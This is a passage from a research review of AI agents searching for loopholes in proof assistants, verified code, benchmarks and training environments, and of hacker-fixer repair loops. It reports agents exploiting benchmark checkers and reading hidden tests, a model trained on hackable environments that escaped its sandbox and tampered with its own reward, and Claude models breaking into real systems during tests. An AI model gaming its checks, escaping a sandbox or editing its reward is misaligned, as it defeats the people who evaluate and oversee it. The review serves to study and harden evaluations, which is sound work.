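*Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a large Rocq proof, with no human input beyond the prompt. Soon afterwards, Stérin used the same model to search for ways to prove a falsehood in the proof assistants themselves. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The Rocq search had better tips from experts, so this difference doesn't show that Lean was safer.

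About four months later, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get a proof of `False` accepted, though Comparator was not affected. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" became known within a week of that release. Trail of Bits found the flaw in Lean's handling of text while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

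Old exploits remain useful after the repair. The Lean Kernel Arena tests every checker on a collection of invalid proofs it should reject and valid proofs it should accept. This collection serves the same purpose as the list of inputs in program synthesis, since a new checker has to get all the old cases right.

Searches of verified software have the same limits. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. A Claude agent ran the search. It wasn't told that the code was verified, in case that made it stop early.

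In 105.8 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs rely on, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The proofs didn't cover either of these. If the runs had been independent random tests of the verified code, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 35 million such inputs cause a memory error. That wouldn't rule out an attack, because attackers don't choose inputs at random and need only one that works.

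### Audits of benchmarks and training environments

Searches of benchmarks find many more loopholes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study ten popular benchmarks, list their flaws and build exploits. The exploits earned nearly full marks on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Other audits went on to repair what they found. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved each checker into a sandbox that the agent couldn't alter, then ran a new version of the hacker-fixer loop. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined solutions that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes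 to its training environments for about a month in April while it rebuilt its review process.

| Audit | Loopholes or faults found | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 219 flaws in 10 benchmarks | Under 10% of tasks hackable on four benchmarks, and none on two of those four |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues | 323 of 1,968 tasks hackable | On 77 tasks, attacks succeeded 17% of the time instead of 39% |
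| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded 70% of the time on 102 tasks | 12% |
| Rajan | 324 wrong solutions in one model's training data | 290 now fail a new test that the correct solution passes |
| Anthropic | Over 10% of training environments flagged | Reinstated only once fixed |

The task counts are less exact than they look. Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860 tasks for what seems to be the same audit, rather than 323 of 1,968. Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

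### Recognising a loophole

In these audits, somebody has to decide whether a passing solution is what the designers wanted. NIST, the US standards agency, considers a measurement invalid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This avoids the question of blame that Hoang raised about Astra and the chess engine, but the auditor still has to know what the evaluator intended.

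Rajan uses each task's reference solution as a stand-in for the intent, and the results show how much an audit needs such a reference. A model that could not see the reference had to find wrong solutions that passed the tests. Of its "exploits" that passed, 31 percent were the correct fix, and an audit that counted every pass would have reported them as loopholes. Repairs were even less reliable. A language model wrote new tests, and 62 percent of those Rajan could check rejected the correct solution. A second model judged that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

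A reference solution can also depart from the intent. In Rajan's first sample of 873 training solutions, 169 behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described. A reviewing model classified only 60 of these as wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the solution followed the written task more closely than the reference did. No person checked the verdicts, and two models that reviewed all 169 cases disagreed on a fifth of them.

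Some intentions can't be checked from the result. Zhong, Segal and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test environment, the outcome looks the same if the agent just deletes the file. A checker given only that outcome must accept both behaviors or reject both, so the designers would have to change what information it gets.

### What remains after a repair

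A repair can stop a particular exploit without closing the loophole behind it. Wang and colleagues found that the original exploits almost always failed after one round of patches. But when their agent searched for new exploits, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. In some of the others, the agent and the checker still ran in the same environment, and patching the code could not separate them.

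In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passing runs and then followed three repairs. In one task, an agent had read protected material in the project's version history. The first repair blocked that route, and repeating the agent's commands no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After a second repair, none of four more attempts reached the hidden material, and one passed honestly. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend testing a repair with both the old exploit and new attempts, and they claim success only for the agents and number of attempts they tested.

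Repeated searching helps, but progress slows. Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers that could read the checker's code. Opus 5's success rate was 96 percent once the checker was in its own sandbox, 77 percent after two rounds of the loop, 67 percent after ten and 63 percent after fifteen. At the pace of the last five rounds, it would take about 80 more to reach zero. The loop still did better than a single large repair based on up to 15 attacks collected beforehand, which left the rate at 73 percent or higher. Each repair in the loop gave the hacker a new checker to attack, which exposed weaknesses that the first set of attacks had missed.

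Whether a search finds loopholes also depends on the model used. On the same 49 programming tasks, Rajan found loopholes in 22 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and in 58 percent with the newer Sonnet 5.5. Engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, yet one-shot attacks by Sonnet 5.5 still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

The strength of the evidence that a repair worked also depends on how many attacks it was tested against. Zeng and colleagues report that, of 295 tasks Opus 5 could originally exploit, 201 withstood three attacks each after repair. Some of those 201 may still be exploitable, because a task on which one attack in five would succeed has a 51 percent chance of withstanding three.

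New environments can also arrive faster than anyone can repair the old ones. Anthropic says this happened in spring 2026, when reward hacks and faulty set-ups appeared faster than it could filter or fix them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. In September, Anthropic added that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

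### Reporting a loophole or using it

The same search can be harmless or harmful, depending on how its results are used. If Hulin had used the kernel bug to pass off a false theorem, the same search would have produced a fraud. In the hacker-fixer loop, each successful attack goes to a fixer instead of a leaderboard. Developers can therefore use a model's high $a$, its ability to find loopholes, to lower $h$, the chance that a candidate passes by exploiting one. This should reduce cheating even if the model's $u$, its tendency to use the loopholes it finds, stays the same.

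One objection is that practice in finding loopholes might itself raise $u$. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models all misbehaved less.

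But that model earned its rewards by exploiting loopholes, and nothing in the account suggests that it could have earned them by reporting loopholes instead. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes can lead it to misbehave in other ways, which is a narrower claim than the objection. The earlier finding that permission to hack during training largely prevented this wider misbehaviour also suggests that an authorised search would do less harm.

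The hacker-fixer studies don't settle the matter, because they prompted the hacker without training it. Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop during reinforcement learning to future work. If developers trained a hacker on its successful attacks, they would be rewarding much the same actions as in Anthropic's experiment, and the only difference would be whether those actions were permitted.

Permission to search also doesn't guarantee that a model will respect the limits of the search. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says such tests select for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. It still asks outside testers to have a model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to tell the model to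 stop and report if it gets out. This seems reasonable to me because the supervision and lack of internet access limit the damage if the model ignores the instruction.

Researchers could test the objection by training two copies of a model on the same faulty environments, rewarding one for passing the checker and the other only for reports that let someone else reproduce the loophole. They would then compare both with a copy without this training on unrelated tasks where cheating was possible. If the reporting copy cheated more than the copy without this training, practice in finding loopholes would be harmful even without a reward for using them, and developers should keep the models they train to find loopholes separate from the ones they release.

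Rewarding a model for reporting loopholes would require a good checker for the reports. Rajan's attacker often returned the correct fix when asked for a wrong one, so a model could collect the reward by reporting legitimate solutions as loopholes.
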